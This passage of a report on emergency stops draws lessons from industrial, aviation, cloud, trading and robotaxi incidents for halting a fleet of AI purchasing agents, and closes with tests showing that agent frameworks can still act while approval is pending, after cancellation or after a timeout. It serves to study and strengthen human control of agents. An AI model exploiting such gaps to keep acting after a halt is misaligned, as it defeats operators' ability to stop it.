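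The US Chemical Safety Board's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) explains that Safe Park stopped the flow of oil into the reactor but left flammable hydrocarbons in a neighboring column. Two barriers had to keep them away from the part of the unit that contained air: a layer of powdered catalyst on top of a closed valve, and steam pressure in the reactor. The precipitator, a pollution filter that produces sparks in normal operation, stayed switched on.

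The valve had eroded over six years of operation, and the catalyst leaked through it. The first barrier failed within minutes, leaving steam as the only one.

On the morning of February 18, steam was escaping from a pipe joint that workers had opened to repair the turbine. To let them approach it, supervisors reduced one of the main steam flows into the reactor from about 20,000 pounds an hour to 7,500. They relied on a procedure from a similar repair in 2012, which set a minimum of 2,000. But the minimum did not allow for a leaking valve, and a separate leak had raised the pressure in the column. Hydrocarbons flowed back through the reactor and the valve toward the precipitator. Personal gas alarms led operators to raise the steam flow again, but too late to prevent the explosion. It threw a large piece of debris onto scaffolding around two tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

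One manager had noticed the problem that morning. Meeting notes from before the explosion include the question "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?", referring to the 2012 procedure. The refinery had never set safe limits for Safe Park or decided which conditions required a full shutdown, so staff had no rule for answering that question.

A paused fleet is in a similar position, because the agents keep their memory, connections and keys. Suppose the purchasing agents stay paused only as long as they can read a "pause" setting on a shared server. If restarting the server erases that setting, all 10,000 agents may resume. The company should list everything that a pause depends on, confirm that each item is working when the pause begins, and decide in advance when to revoke the keys instead, for example when the server stops responding or a pause lasts longer than four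 hours. Perez notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't specify what counts as one.

The CSB's *Status Change Summary* records that the refinery's next owner wrote a procedure for Safe Park and that the precipitator now switches off when the unit's main air blower stops. The CSB also recommended that the refinery specify what each safety device must do, and how to test it, in every mode of operation, including standby. At Torrance, this would have meant checking whether the closed valve could still hold back the catalyst before relying on it.

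## Accidents in which people did not use the stop

The purchasing company's halt has a PFD of 0.004 with monthly tests, but that figure applies only when someone triggers the halt. If the manager on duty fails to act in one emergency out of five, the fleet keeps running in about 20% of emergencies, and a perfect halt path would barely change that. In several accidents, people had a stop within reach and did not use it, or restarted a system that had already stopped.

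### Landings that pilots should have broken off

Airlines can measure how often pilots ignore a stop, because they compare recorded flight data with a written rule. An approach to a runway is *unstable* if, below a set height, the aircraft is too fast, is sinking too quickly or is not yet set up for landing. Most airlines then require a *go-around*, in which the pilots climb away and try again. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, estimates that up to 4% of approaches are unstable and that pilots go around in about 3% of those. If 4% of 10,000 approaches were unstable, pilots would land from about 388 of the 400 they should have broken off.

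To find out why, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots. If a pilot had recently experienced both a go-around and an unstable approach that ended in a landing, the researchers randomly chose which one to ask the pilot to recall.

| Pilots' answers | Went around | Landed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was risky or unmanageable (scale to 6) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| The company would support a go-around (scale to 6) | 5.1 | 5.0 |
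| Peer pressure to land influenced the decision (scale to 4) | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Company pressure to land influenced the decision (scale to 4) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| The company reprimands pilots for go-arounds | 7% | 4% |
| The company reprimands pilots for unstable approaches | 50% | 45% |
| We should not have made that decision (scale to 6) | 1.4 | 4.2 |

Of the possible causes in the table, perception of danger differed most between pilots who landed and pilots who went around. Fear of blame explains little, because both groups expected the company's support and few pilots reported reprimands for going around. Company pressure to land was weak and nearly equal in the two groups, while pressure from colleagues was slightly stronger among pilots who landed. Colleagues can also encourage a crew to go around, and 56% of pilots who went around remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared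 with 13% of those who landed.

The pilots were recalling events from about three years earlier, and landing safely may have made the approach seem less dangerous in hindsight. The approaches may also have differed in danger, since pilots reported wind shear in 20% of the go-arounds and 13% of the landings, and poor visibility in 19% of the go-arounds and 10% of the landings. Even so, many of the pilots who landed thought afterwards that landing had been the wrong decision.

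Most of the landings were uneventful, which makes it easier to ignore the rule next time. Blajev and Curtis call this "normalization of deviance", a term from research on the space shuttle disasters.

### A familiar explanation at Enbridge

On July 25, 2010, Enbridge's Line 6B oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. The nearest pump station shut down automatically, and alarms appeared in the control center in Edmonton, Canada. The staff attributed the alarms to *column separation*, a bubble of vapor in a pipe that is not completely full. Pumping in more oil closes such a bubble, but if the pipe is leaking, it also makes more oil spill out.

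Enbridge's rule for this situation required staff to shut the line down if they could not resolve the problem within ten minutes. The Tyee's *Marking 20 years* (2012) traces the rule to a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, in which Enbridge also kept pumping for more than an hour and spilled 1.7 million gallons.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) reports that staff restarted the line at 4:04 the next morning and ran it for about an hour. A shift leader relied on an unapproved draft procedure that allowed the line to run for more than ten minutes if the pipe needed time to fill. The operator was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. He told a colleague at the terminal that either the pipe had drained "or else I'm leaking."

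At 7:20 a.m., staff restarted the pipeline a second time, for half an hour. The two restarts added about 683,000 gallons, 81% of the spill. Staff had permission for a third restart when a gas utility worker phoned to report oil in a creek, more than 17 hours after the rupture. The cleanup had cost over $767 million by 2012.

The operators had the authority to stop the flow, and the NTSB found that they could do so without fear of repercussions from the company. But they deferred to the analyst responsible for the leak-detection software, who called its alarm "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. This reasoning was circular, since a rupture produces readings similar to those of column separation and nobody had ruled one out. The land around Marshall is also nearly flat, which makes column separation unlikely.

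The operator, the shift leaders and an on-call supervisor all discussed the problem, but they relied on the same analyst's explanation, so their apparent agreement was a common-cause failure. The terminal operator told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak and that the analyst had dismissed it.

The staff found the wrong explanation, column separation, more convincing because it was common during startups and shutdowns, and few of them had ever dealt with a rupture. One operator told investigators that colleagues had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit. The NTSB compared this to the "culture of deviance" before the *Challenger* disaster.

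The lack of outside reports also reassured them. About an hour before the utility worker's call, a shift leader asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager saw no need, partly because nobody had phoned the company, and approved another restart. According to The Tyee, he knew why the ten-minute rule existed. Residents had been calling 911 about a smell since the previous evening. Firefighters had searched for natural gas and found none, and the dispatchers never contacted Enbridge. The purchasing company's manager could make the same mistake if suppliers reported duplicate orders to their own sales staff, so that manager should phone a few suppliers before concluding that the orders are correct.

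### Waiting for an order

On April 20, 2010, gas and drilling mud surged up from a well beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Two explosions followed, and 11 people died. The rig had an emergency disconnect system that was supposed to seal the well and release the rig, which would have cut off the fire's fuel.

Two people shared command of the rig. Professional Mariner quotes the Coast Guard's finding that the offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the captain was in charge when it was between locations or in an emergency. When the explosions began, authority did not immediately pass to the captain, who asked the manager's permission to disconnect. Oil & Gas IQ's *Gavels in the Gulf* reports that all sides at the later trial generally accepted that the captain had waited for the manager's permission.

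The testimony conflicts on how much this mattered. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), the supervisor at the disconnect panel had already tried to activate the system by the time the captain received permission. The panel appeared to respond normally, but the supervisor determined that the signal had never left it. But Fox News' *Workers describe bureaucracy, technical failures before Gulf rig exploded* describes a sworn statement in which the chief engineer said the man at the panel had told him that he needed approval first. Witnesses also disagreed about who gave the order. The Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010) covers a hearing at which a witness acknowledged that his company had no written policy on handing over command.

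Unclear authority may have delayed the order, but an earlier one might not have saved the rig. Investigators found that the blowout had buckled the drill pipe, leaving it out of reach of the blades that should have cut it and sealed the well (Los Angeles Times, *BP, contractors violated safety rules, U.S. inquiry finds*, 2011).

The crew had a better chance to act before the second explosion, which occurred in or near an engine room. Gas alarms were sounding on the bridge, but nobody shut down the engines by hand. The Coast Guard found that the bridge crew had no training or procedure for deciding when to do so. It concluded that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in that area.

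There are also signs that people on the rig were reluctant to raise the alarm. The chief engineer said he heard the captain screaming at a worker for pressing the distress button. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* quotes the Coast Guard's finding that the crew violated procedure by not sounding the general alarm after two gas detectors activated, possibly because visiting executives were aboard. Neither detail shows that fear of blame delayed the disconnect.

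Unclear authority is harder to resolve when the people who can stop an operation work somewhere else. On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Platforms connected to it by pipeline kept producing while it burned, and a halt on Piper Alpha alone could not cut off everything that fed the fire. The decision to stop the other platforms fell to managers who were miles away and had only a partial view of the emergency.

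*Piper Alpha Lessons for Life Cycle Safety Management* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) explains that each pipeline had an emergency shutdown valve on Piper Alpha. But such a valve cannot hold back what is in the pipe on its seaward side. Loss Prevention Bulletin records that the gas line from the Tartan platform ruptured about 20 minutes after the accident began and initially released three tonnes of gas a second. Two more gas lines ruptured over the following hour. Stopping the other platforms earlier would have reduced the flow toward the fire, but the lines already held gas under pressure. A few days before the accident, the line to the Claymore platform had been at about 1,000 psi, nearly 70 times atmospheric pressure.

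Connected fleets could have the same problem. If the purchasing company halts the purchasing fleet, a retailer's agents may keep sending it requests, which pile up until the restart. The two companies should agree in advance that a halt by either one stops the requests, so that the retailer's manager doesn't have to judge an emergency from a distance.

### Bystanders at an escalator

Anyone may press the stop button on a public escalator, and the danger is often obvious. Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and that two pulled at him briefly before moving on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator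 Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past before someone called 911, roughly 18 minutes after the fall.

One explanation is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each witness leaves it to someone else to act. But a video cannot show what the riders were thinking. Some may not have realized he was choking, and the two who pulled at him may not have known about the button. Perez also cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, so someone usually does act, at least in conflicts.

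Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death* reports that the transit authority began showing riders where to find the stop buttons after the video became public in May. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a June incident in which passers-by stopped another escalator that had caught someone's clothing, and the person was unhurt. On July 31, a woman's clothing caught in an escalator at Davis station. The person ahead of her pressed the stop button, and she escaped with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026).

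The campaign may have helped, but two cases are weak evidence. Riders could have learned the same lesson from news of the death, and the person ahead in July was close to the fall. Riders may also have pressed the buttons promptly before the campaign without it being reported, since a prompt stop seldom makes the news.

An alert sent to 30 employees in a shared chat channel can lead to the same inaction, because each can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. The purchasing company should send the alert to one named person, and to a second if the first does not respond within a few minutes.

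### When hesitation is reasonable

Stopping can itself be dangerous. Pilots told Blajev and Curtis's researchers that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Blajev and Curtis accept that crews should go around only when landing is riskier. An escalator that stops without warning can injure its riders. The Deepwater Horizon used its engines to hold its position above the well, so shutting them down in response to a false gas alarm could have caused it to drift while still attached to the well.

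Hindsight also makes a decision to continue look worse than it was. Investigators study the alarm that turned out to be real, but seldom the many similar ones that staff correctly dismissed. At Enbridge, column separation was the usual explanation for such alarms.

The trigger threshold helps separate reasonable hesitation from a mistake. Suppose that keeping Line 6B shut for an inspection would have cost $1 million, and that restarting a ruptured line would have added $100 million to the damage. Keeping it shut would then have been the better choice if the chance of a rupture was above 1%. Most of the oil was failing to arrive, so the chance was probably well above that, even if nearly all earlier alarms had been false.

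For many AI agents, a short pause does little harm, so operators have less reason to hesitate than pilots do. Where a pause is dangerous, operators need to decide beforehand which signals justify a stop.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

*Stop-work authority* gives every worker permission to stop an unsafe job. It might have helped on the Deepwater Horizon, where the crew was unsure who could give the order. Enbridge's operators and the riders at Davis station already had the authority to stop, but permission does not help a person who thinks that nothing is wrong.

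Protection from blame is similarly limited, because the pilots who landed also expected their companies to support a go-around. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines also follow up on every landing from an unstable approach, without punishing the crew, and set targets for compliance. A couple of airlines reported nearly 100% compliance, which suggests crews can follow the rule. However, those figures come from off-the-record conversations and do not establish which measures made the difference.

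A *default-to-stop rule* requires people to justify continuing. Examples are Enbridge's ten-minute rule, the go-around rule and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms about its agents. The first two show that staff can ignore such a rule for years. At Enbridge, staff needed only a plausible explanation to keep pumping. A stricter rule would have required a measurement that only an intact pipe could produce, such as a normal volume of oil arriving at the terminal.

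People are also more likely to follow a rule they consider realistic. Many airlines require a stable approach from 1,000 feet, but surveyed pilots thought they could still correct their speed and rate of descent at about 500 feet. The Flight Safety Foundation drafted new criteria and planned to try them in operation before adopting them. In *Pilot Evaluation of Proposed Go-Around Criteria for Transport Category Aircraft*, Campbell, Zaal and colleagues had pilots fly approaches in full-flight simulators and collected their views on proposed criteria. The purchasing company could replay a year of recorded alarms, let its managers decide when to halt, and investigate the cases where their decisions differ from the written rule.

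Drills have to include everyone who will take part in the decision. Enbridge's operators practiced responding to leaks every year, but they trained individually, with instructors playing their colleagues. The analysts, shift leaders and supervisors did not train with them. The NTSB recommended joint exercises twice a year, citing research that team training improves performance. An exercise for the purchasing company could include a respected engineer who insists that a real alarm is false.

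Automatic trips go further by stopping the system without waiting for a person to decide. The Deepwater Horizon's gas detectors could have shut down the engines, but they were set only to sound alarms. Based on their survey, Blajev and Curtis think automatic alerts could be the single most effective measure for pilots, though an alert still leaves the decision to the crew.

Line 6B shows why an automatic trip also needs a restriction on restarts. The pump station stopped automatically when the pipe ruptured, and people restarted it. The next table gives estimates, assuming a constant pumping rate, of how much oil the restarts would have added if the pumps had tripped ten minutes after each restart's first leak alarm.

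| Arrangement | Minutes of pumping | Oil added (gallons) |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 91 | 683,000 |
| Automatic trip in each restart | 44 | 330,000 |
| Automatic trip, and no second restart | 18 | 135,000 |

The trip alone would have roughly halved the added oil, and blocking the second restart would have cut it by about 80%. But the trip would also have stopped the line during prolonged, harmless column separation, and staff might then have found ways to bypass it. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had set some gas detectors not to sound an alarm, so that false alarms would not wake sleeping people.

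The purchasing company could turn its ten-minute delay for weaker alarms into a default-to-stop rule, so that the fleet would halt when the time ran out unless the manager had confirmed a sample of orders with suppliers. Any employee could halt the agents at any time, but a restart would need approval from someone who had not helped diagnose the problem and had independently checked the suppliers' records.

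## Mass stops of software services, trading systems and robotaxis

Cloud providers, trading firms and robotaxi companies control many copies of the same software from one place, as the purchasing company does. A single change can reach every copy within seconds. Some of these companies have had to stop a whole fleet quickly, and others have stopped one by accident. Reports from the companies and regulators often give the times of these events to the minute.

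### Google's red button

Every request that a customer's program sends to Google Cloud passes through Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and is within its quota. Google runs a copy in each region. On May 29, 2025, Google added a quota check and a "red button" to switch it off. Engineers released the code one region at a time and saw no problem, because no policy used the check yet.

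On June 12, an automated update introduced a policy with blank fields. It spread worldwide within seconds, and the copies of Service Control in every region began crashing repeatedly. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report, which gives these times:

| Time since the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are working on the incident |
| 10 minutes | They have found the cause and are preparing the red button |
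| 25 minutes | The red button is ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The rollout is complete, and smaller regions recover first |
| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public notice |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The us-central1 region recovers fully |

Engineers spent 10 of the first 40 minutes finding the cause and the other 30 preparing and rolling out a stop they had planned two weeks earlier. A company that measures only how long its managers take to decide on a halt would miss most of such a delay.

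In some larger regions, many copies of Service Control then restarted at once and overloaded the database they all read from. The usual way to prevent this is *randomized exponential backoff*, in which each program waits a random time before trying again and waits longer after each failure. Service Control lacked this, so engineers had to send some traffic to other databases and limit how many copies could start.

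Agents could cause the same surge when a halt ends. Suppose the purchasing company's login service can handle 50 logins a second, and each agent gives up after ten seconds and tries again. If all 10,000 agents reconnect at once, 500 log in during the first ten seconds and 9,500 retry, perhaps while the service is still processing their abandoned requests. Spreading the restart over ten minutes would produce about 17 logins a second, a third of the service's capacity.

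The outage also left Google's customers with unfinished work. GitLab's *Incident Review* lists delayed jobs and failed uploads at the company, which hosts software projects. According to Google's preliminary report, copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, several products had backlogs for up to an hour after engineers dealt with the main fault. GitLab's list of affected services includes the service that manages identities and access. A company that revokes its agents' keys through that service might have been unable to halt them.

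Google's status page failed in the same outage, and some customers' monitoring also ran on Google Cloud, so they had no warning. Google promised to keep both running in future outages. It also promised to distribute global data in stages, add backoff, and release important code switched off by default.

### Cloudflare's kill switch

On December 5, 2025, a kill switch triggered an outage at Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for websites. Engineers were adjusting the filter to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, and an internal testing tool did not support the change. Cloudflare (2025) reports that staff followed the standard procedure and turned the tool off with a kill switch they had used several times before.

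The filter works through a list of rules, each with an action such as "block" or "log". The testing tool relied on a rule with the action "execute", which runs a second list of rules. Nobody had ever applied the kill switch to an "execute" rule. The software correctly skipped the second list, but a later step tried to read the list's missing results and failed. The error had been in the code for years.

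Websites began returning errors at 8:47 UTC, and automatic alerts followed at 8:50. Engineers reversed the change at 9:11, and service returned a minute later. The outage affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Customers on a newer version of the software, written in a different programming language, were unaffected because that version did not contain the error.

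The kill switch's earlier successes did not show that it would work on "execute" rules. Agents that delegate part of a task to another agent present a similar risk. If a halt removes the second agent, the first agent's software may crash when it tries to read the missing result. The purchasing company's sample halts should therefore include every type of task, even rare ones.

Cloudflare's kill switch also reached every server within seconds. That speed is valuable in an emergency, but switching off a testing tool was not urgent. Staff could have tried the change on a few servers first. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a commentary on software reliability, still favors kill switches because operators need ways to change a running system when it behaves unexpectedly.

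Another change that spread to the whole network had caused an outage of more than two hours on November 18. Cloudflare had started but not finished work on safeguards, including gradual release of configuration changes. Two weeks after the December outage, Cloudflare (2025) announced a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which gave such work priority over everything else.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

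Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its order router malfunctioned for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, programmers moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the old function. If run, it would no longer stop when the order was filled, and this defect stayed hidden for seven years.

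In July 2012, a Knight technician installed new code on seven of the order router's eight servers but missed the last one. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function. When trading opened on August 1, orders with that setting made the eighth server keep sending smaller orders. Knight received 212 customer orders and made 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved, and its staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Those servers then began to run the old function too.

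Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unintended trades then accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order, and the monitoring screen did not display it. If the unwanted holdings grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within about a second.

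Knight could have built an automatic stop, since one of its other trading groups already had a loss-triggered one for certain strategies. The SEC concluded that technology staff also needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software releases, order routers, capital limits and incident response.

### Cancelled orders and open positions

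When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. These positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran. Cancelling every outstanding order would have prevented further trades but left those positions open. Knight needed market access to close them, so disconnecting completely could have delayed the cleanup.

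In November 2010, the SEC adopted the US rule that Knight later broke. It requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be duplicates. In the European Union, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill functionality" since January 2018. They must be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they are connected to. They must also be able to identify the algorithm behind each order, which makes a narrower halt possible.

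Both rules apply to orders that have not yet become trades, so neither can reverse a completed purchase. The purchasing company would have the same problem with goods already on their way. It could keep a separate key, out of the agents' reach, that can cancel orders and arrange returns but cannot buy. Staff could then begin compensation while the purchasing keys remained revoked.

### Waymo cars in a power failure

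On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted this precaution when its service was new.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator, some traffic lights were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo started returning cars to the depot because of power failures at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed, which left some cars standing at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or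 bring them back. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This is a count of stops, though city officials and reporters have described more than 1,500 stalled cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, and Waymo told KQED of 62 such retrievals (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

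Few of the cars needed towing, but even a temporary stop could do harm. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said the surge in requests that had stopped its cars also delayed the hotline, which the city relied on to get them moved.

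Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. Halted agents can also wait on one another. If a purchasing agent needs budget approval from a second halted agent, restarting only the first will not let the purchase go ahead.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power failures, which should reduce the number of requests. It also added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. From July 1, 2026, a California law requires robotaxi operators to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

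Days after that deadline, several Waymo cars ran out of battery in heavy Fourth of July traffic and needed towing, according to a company statement reported in KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). A representative in Congress then proposed a federal bill on hotlines and training for emergency workers. As with the car batteries, a waiting system may still be using up something it needs to restart. For a paused agent, that could be a login session that expires.

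### Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said at least 100 robotaxis had stopped.

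For *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some robotaxis.

Police blamed a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central systems than suffered a fault in their driving software. According to 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the lost connection triggered a safety rule to stop on the spot. If so, the cars behaved as designed, but in a place where stopping was dangerous. Zhu thinks they should have been able to pull over.

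Passengers had mixed success getting help. One told reporters that someone answered the emergency button within seconds and let him out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another pressed the button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). He had to phone customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

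Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day. A few weeks later, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, which also kept Baidu's competitors from expanding. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) adds that local governments had to tighten their safety reviews. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026) reported in July that China had lifted the suspension. In August, Baidu's cars returned to a few outlying districts of Wuhan.

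A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, addresses the suspected cause by requiring a car that loses its connection or its remote help to choose a reasonable course of action by itself. The US still had no federal safety law for autonomous vehicles in May (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

Like the cars in Wuhan, the purchasing agents with expiring keys stop when they lose contact with a central service. The company should make sure that an agent can finish or safely abandon its current order without that service. For example, the agent software could check before each order that its key will remain valid long enough to complete and record the order.

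### Immediate stop, controlled stop or simpler mode

The robotaxi and Google cases illustrate three ways to respond when a fleet is in trouble.

| Response | Example | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | Baidu's cars stop where they are | Very little | The place or moment may be unsafe |
| Controlled stop | Waymo's cars pull over, park and return to depots in groups | Time, somewhere to go and software that still works | It may be too slow |
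| Simpler mode | Google's service runs without one quota check | A mode that engineers built and tested beforehand | It may remove a protection |

The best way to stop a fleet depends largely on whether the fault is in the fleet itself. Waymo's cars could still drive, so they could park themselves. Knight's router was the source of the unwanted orders, so disconnecting it immediately was the better choice. If the purchasing company suspects that its model is faulty, its simpler mode should work without the model. For example, a fixed rule could reorder what the company bought last month, up to a spending limit.

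A simpler mode can also fail if it relies on people. If each of the 10,000 purchasing agents had to ask for approval once during a disturbance, ten employees who each answered one request a minute would need nearly 17 hours to answer them all. Waymo's precaution worked in smaller power failures, but the company had to revise it for a larger fleet.

After their outages, Google and Cloudflare both decided that more of their checks should *fail open*, meaning that traffic continues when a check breaks. The fail-closed design with expiring keys does the opposite. Failing open makes sense for a quota check because a few excess requests do less harm than a global outage. The decision is harder for Cloudflare because unfiltered traffic may include attacks, and it plans to let customers choose whether some services fail open or closed.

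Whether the purchasing company should halt its agents when their monitors fail depends on whether monitors and agents tend to fail together. Suppose all the monitors fail for an hour. If real emergencies come once in ten years and are unrelated to monitor failures, the expected loss from letting the agents continue is about $57, far less than the $50,000 cost of a halt. But if there is a 2% chance that the fault in the monitors has also caused an emergency, the expected loss is $100,000 and the agents should stop. The company should therefore halt the agents sooner when the monitors fail right after a software update than when they fail during a planned network repair.

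### What operators leave out of their reports

Waymo published its account three days after the power failure. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic lights, but it did not say how many cars had stopped or mention that any had blocked an ambulance. It also presented the suspension as its own decision. Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie had phoned the company that day and asked it to remove the cars immediately. It is unclear whether Waymo would have suspended the service then without the call.

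On January 9, a Waymo representative declined to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company disclosed the number of stops three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it still would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

Google and Cloudflare were more open about their technical mistakes, but their reports omit some of the details another company would most want. Google does not explain why preparing the red button took 15 minutes. Cloudflare writes that it identified the problem shortly after making the change, but its timeline has no entry between the alert at 8:50 and the reversal at 9:11. Neither report describes what customers had left half-finished. By early September, Baidu had not published the cause of the Wuhan failure or the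 details of its repairs.

The most revealing account of staff making an emergency worse is the one a regulator wrote about Knight. An operator has reasons to leave such mistakes out of its own report, since customers may sue and competitors will read it.

Published reports also give a poor idea of how long a mass stop usually takes. Cloudflare needed 25 minutes to reverse its change, Google needed 40 to roll out its red button, and Knight needed 45 to stop its router. Waymo's suspension came 55 minutes after the surge in requests. Companies seldom publish accounts of quick stops that harmed nobody, so the typical time may be much shorter.

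The purchasing company could get a fuller account of its own halts by asking the payment provider and several suppliers for their records before writing its report. It should also record each attempt to stop the agents, including failed ones, with the times of the decision and of the last order that got through.

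## Experiments on what agent software does after a stop

Operators choose what to publish about their outages, but anyone can test the stop functions in open-source agent software. Many developers use ready-made agent software, called a *framework*. Frameworks typically offer three ways to stop an agent: a pause for human approval, a cancel command and a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether agents still affect the outside world after these stops.

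### A four-part definition of a stop

Khan calls one execution of a task a *run* and sets four requirements for stopping it:

- While a run waits for approval, no action subject to that approval takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- After the software reports that a run is cancelled or timed out, nothing further from that run takes effect.

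An action takes effect at its *commit point*, the moment when the tool can no longer cancel it, such as when an email tool hands over a message for delivery. The agent may keep computing after a stop, as long as it does not pass another commit point.

No framework formally guarantees all this. Khan infers the requirements from function names and documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes a pause of "graph execution", which suggests that the whole run waits. The tests therefore measure how the software's behavior differs from what an operator would expect, and some of the differences may be deliberate design choices.

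Each test was a tiny workflow of ordinary functions with one stop and a pretend action that wrote a line to a log at its commit point. The tests used no AI model, because the stop functions belong to the framework and a model would only add randomness. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure, so each test had a yes-or-no result.

| Framework | Acts while approval is pending | Repeats an action on resume | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
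|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | Acts, then reports the timeout |

### The four failures step by step

An agent can keep acting while it waits for approval, because frameworks often run several branches of a task at once and a request for approval suspends only its own branch. For example, if a manager has to approve each purchase, the agent might ask for approval in one branch and book the delivery in another. The booking then goes through while the manager is still reading the request, and a rejection comes too late to stop it.

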